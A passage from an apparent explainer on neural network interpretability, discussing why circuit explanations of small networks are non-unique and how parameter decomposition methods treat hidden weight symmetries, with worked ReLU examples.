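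One approach is to look for circuits, subsets of units and connections that solve the task on their own. This search yielded 85 perfect circuits. On average, the units of each circuit could be labeled with logic gates in about 536 consistent ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The opposite approach is to start with an algorithm and use swaps to test which units play the roles of its variables. With only two candidate algorithms, this yielded 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

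Wider networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues found that keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

These explanations all describe one setting of the weights, so moving between settings in a fiber can't account for them. A circuit only had to give the right answers near four binary inputs, not match the network everywhere. A stricter standard would require a circuit to reproduce the network's exact output on every real input. Deleting a connection sets its weight to zero, and the standard symmetries never change how many weights are zero. In an identifiable network, deleting any connection with a non-zero weight must therefore change the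 function, so the only circuit that meets the stricter standard is the whole network, which is no simpler an explanation than the weights themselves.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms in the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) motivates this on the grounds that methods that study activations don't yet provide a standard way to divide a model into mechanisms, and that training encodes the mechanisms in the weights. The method expresses the full list of parameters as a sum of components, each of which can span several layers.

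*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the components add up to the original parameters, that each input need as few of them as possible, and that each component be simple. Components that meet these requirements count as the network's mechanisms by definition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds the requirement that any subset containing the components an input needs must give the right output for that input.

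These requirements suit some hidden symmetries well. According to *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), such methods find directions in which the parameters can change without affecting the output on part of the data, and moving along a continuous hidden symmetry leaves the output unchanged on every input. For example, the parameters of [[x₁ + 3]₊ − [x₂]₊ − 4]₊ are the sum of those of the network with its hidden line at x₁ = 0 and a component that adds 3 to one bias and subtracts 3 from the other. Removing all or part of this component leaves the function unchanged, so a decomposition that separates it out removes the arbitrary threshold.

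We can write a flipped network as the original network plus the difference between their weights. The difference isn't needed on any input, because removing all of it restores the original network, which computes the same function. If components can only be fully present or fully absent, the requirements therefore allow the original network to count as the flipped network's mechanism. However, removing half the difference gives [[x₁ − x₂/2]₊ − 1]₊, which outputs 3 at (5, 2) instead of 2. A method that also requires correct outputs after partial removal would reject this decomposition and treat the flip as a difference in mechanism.
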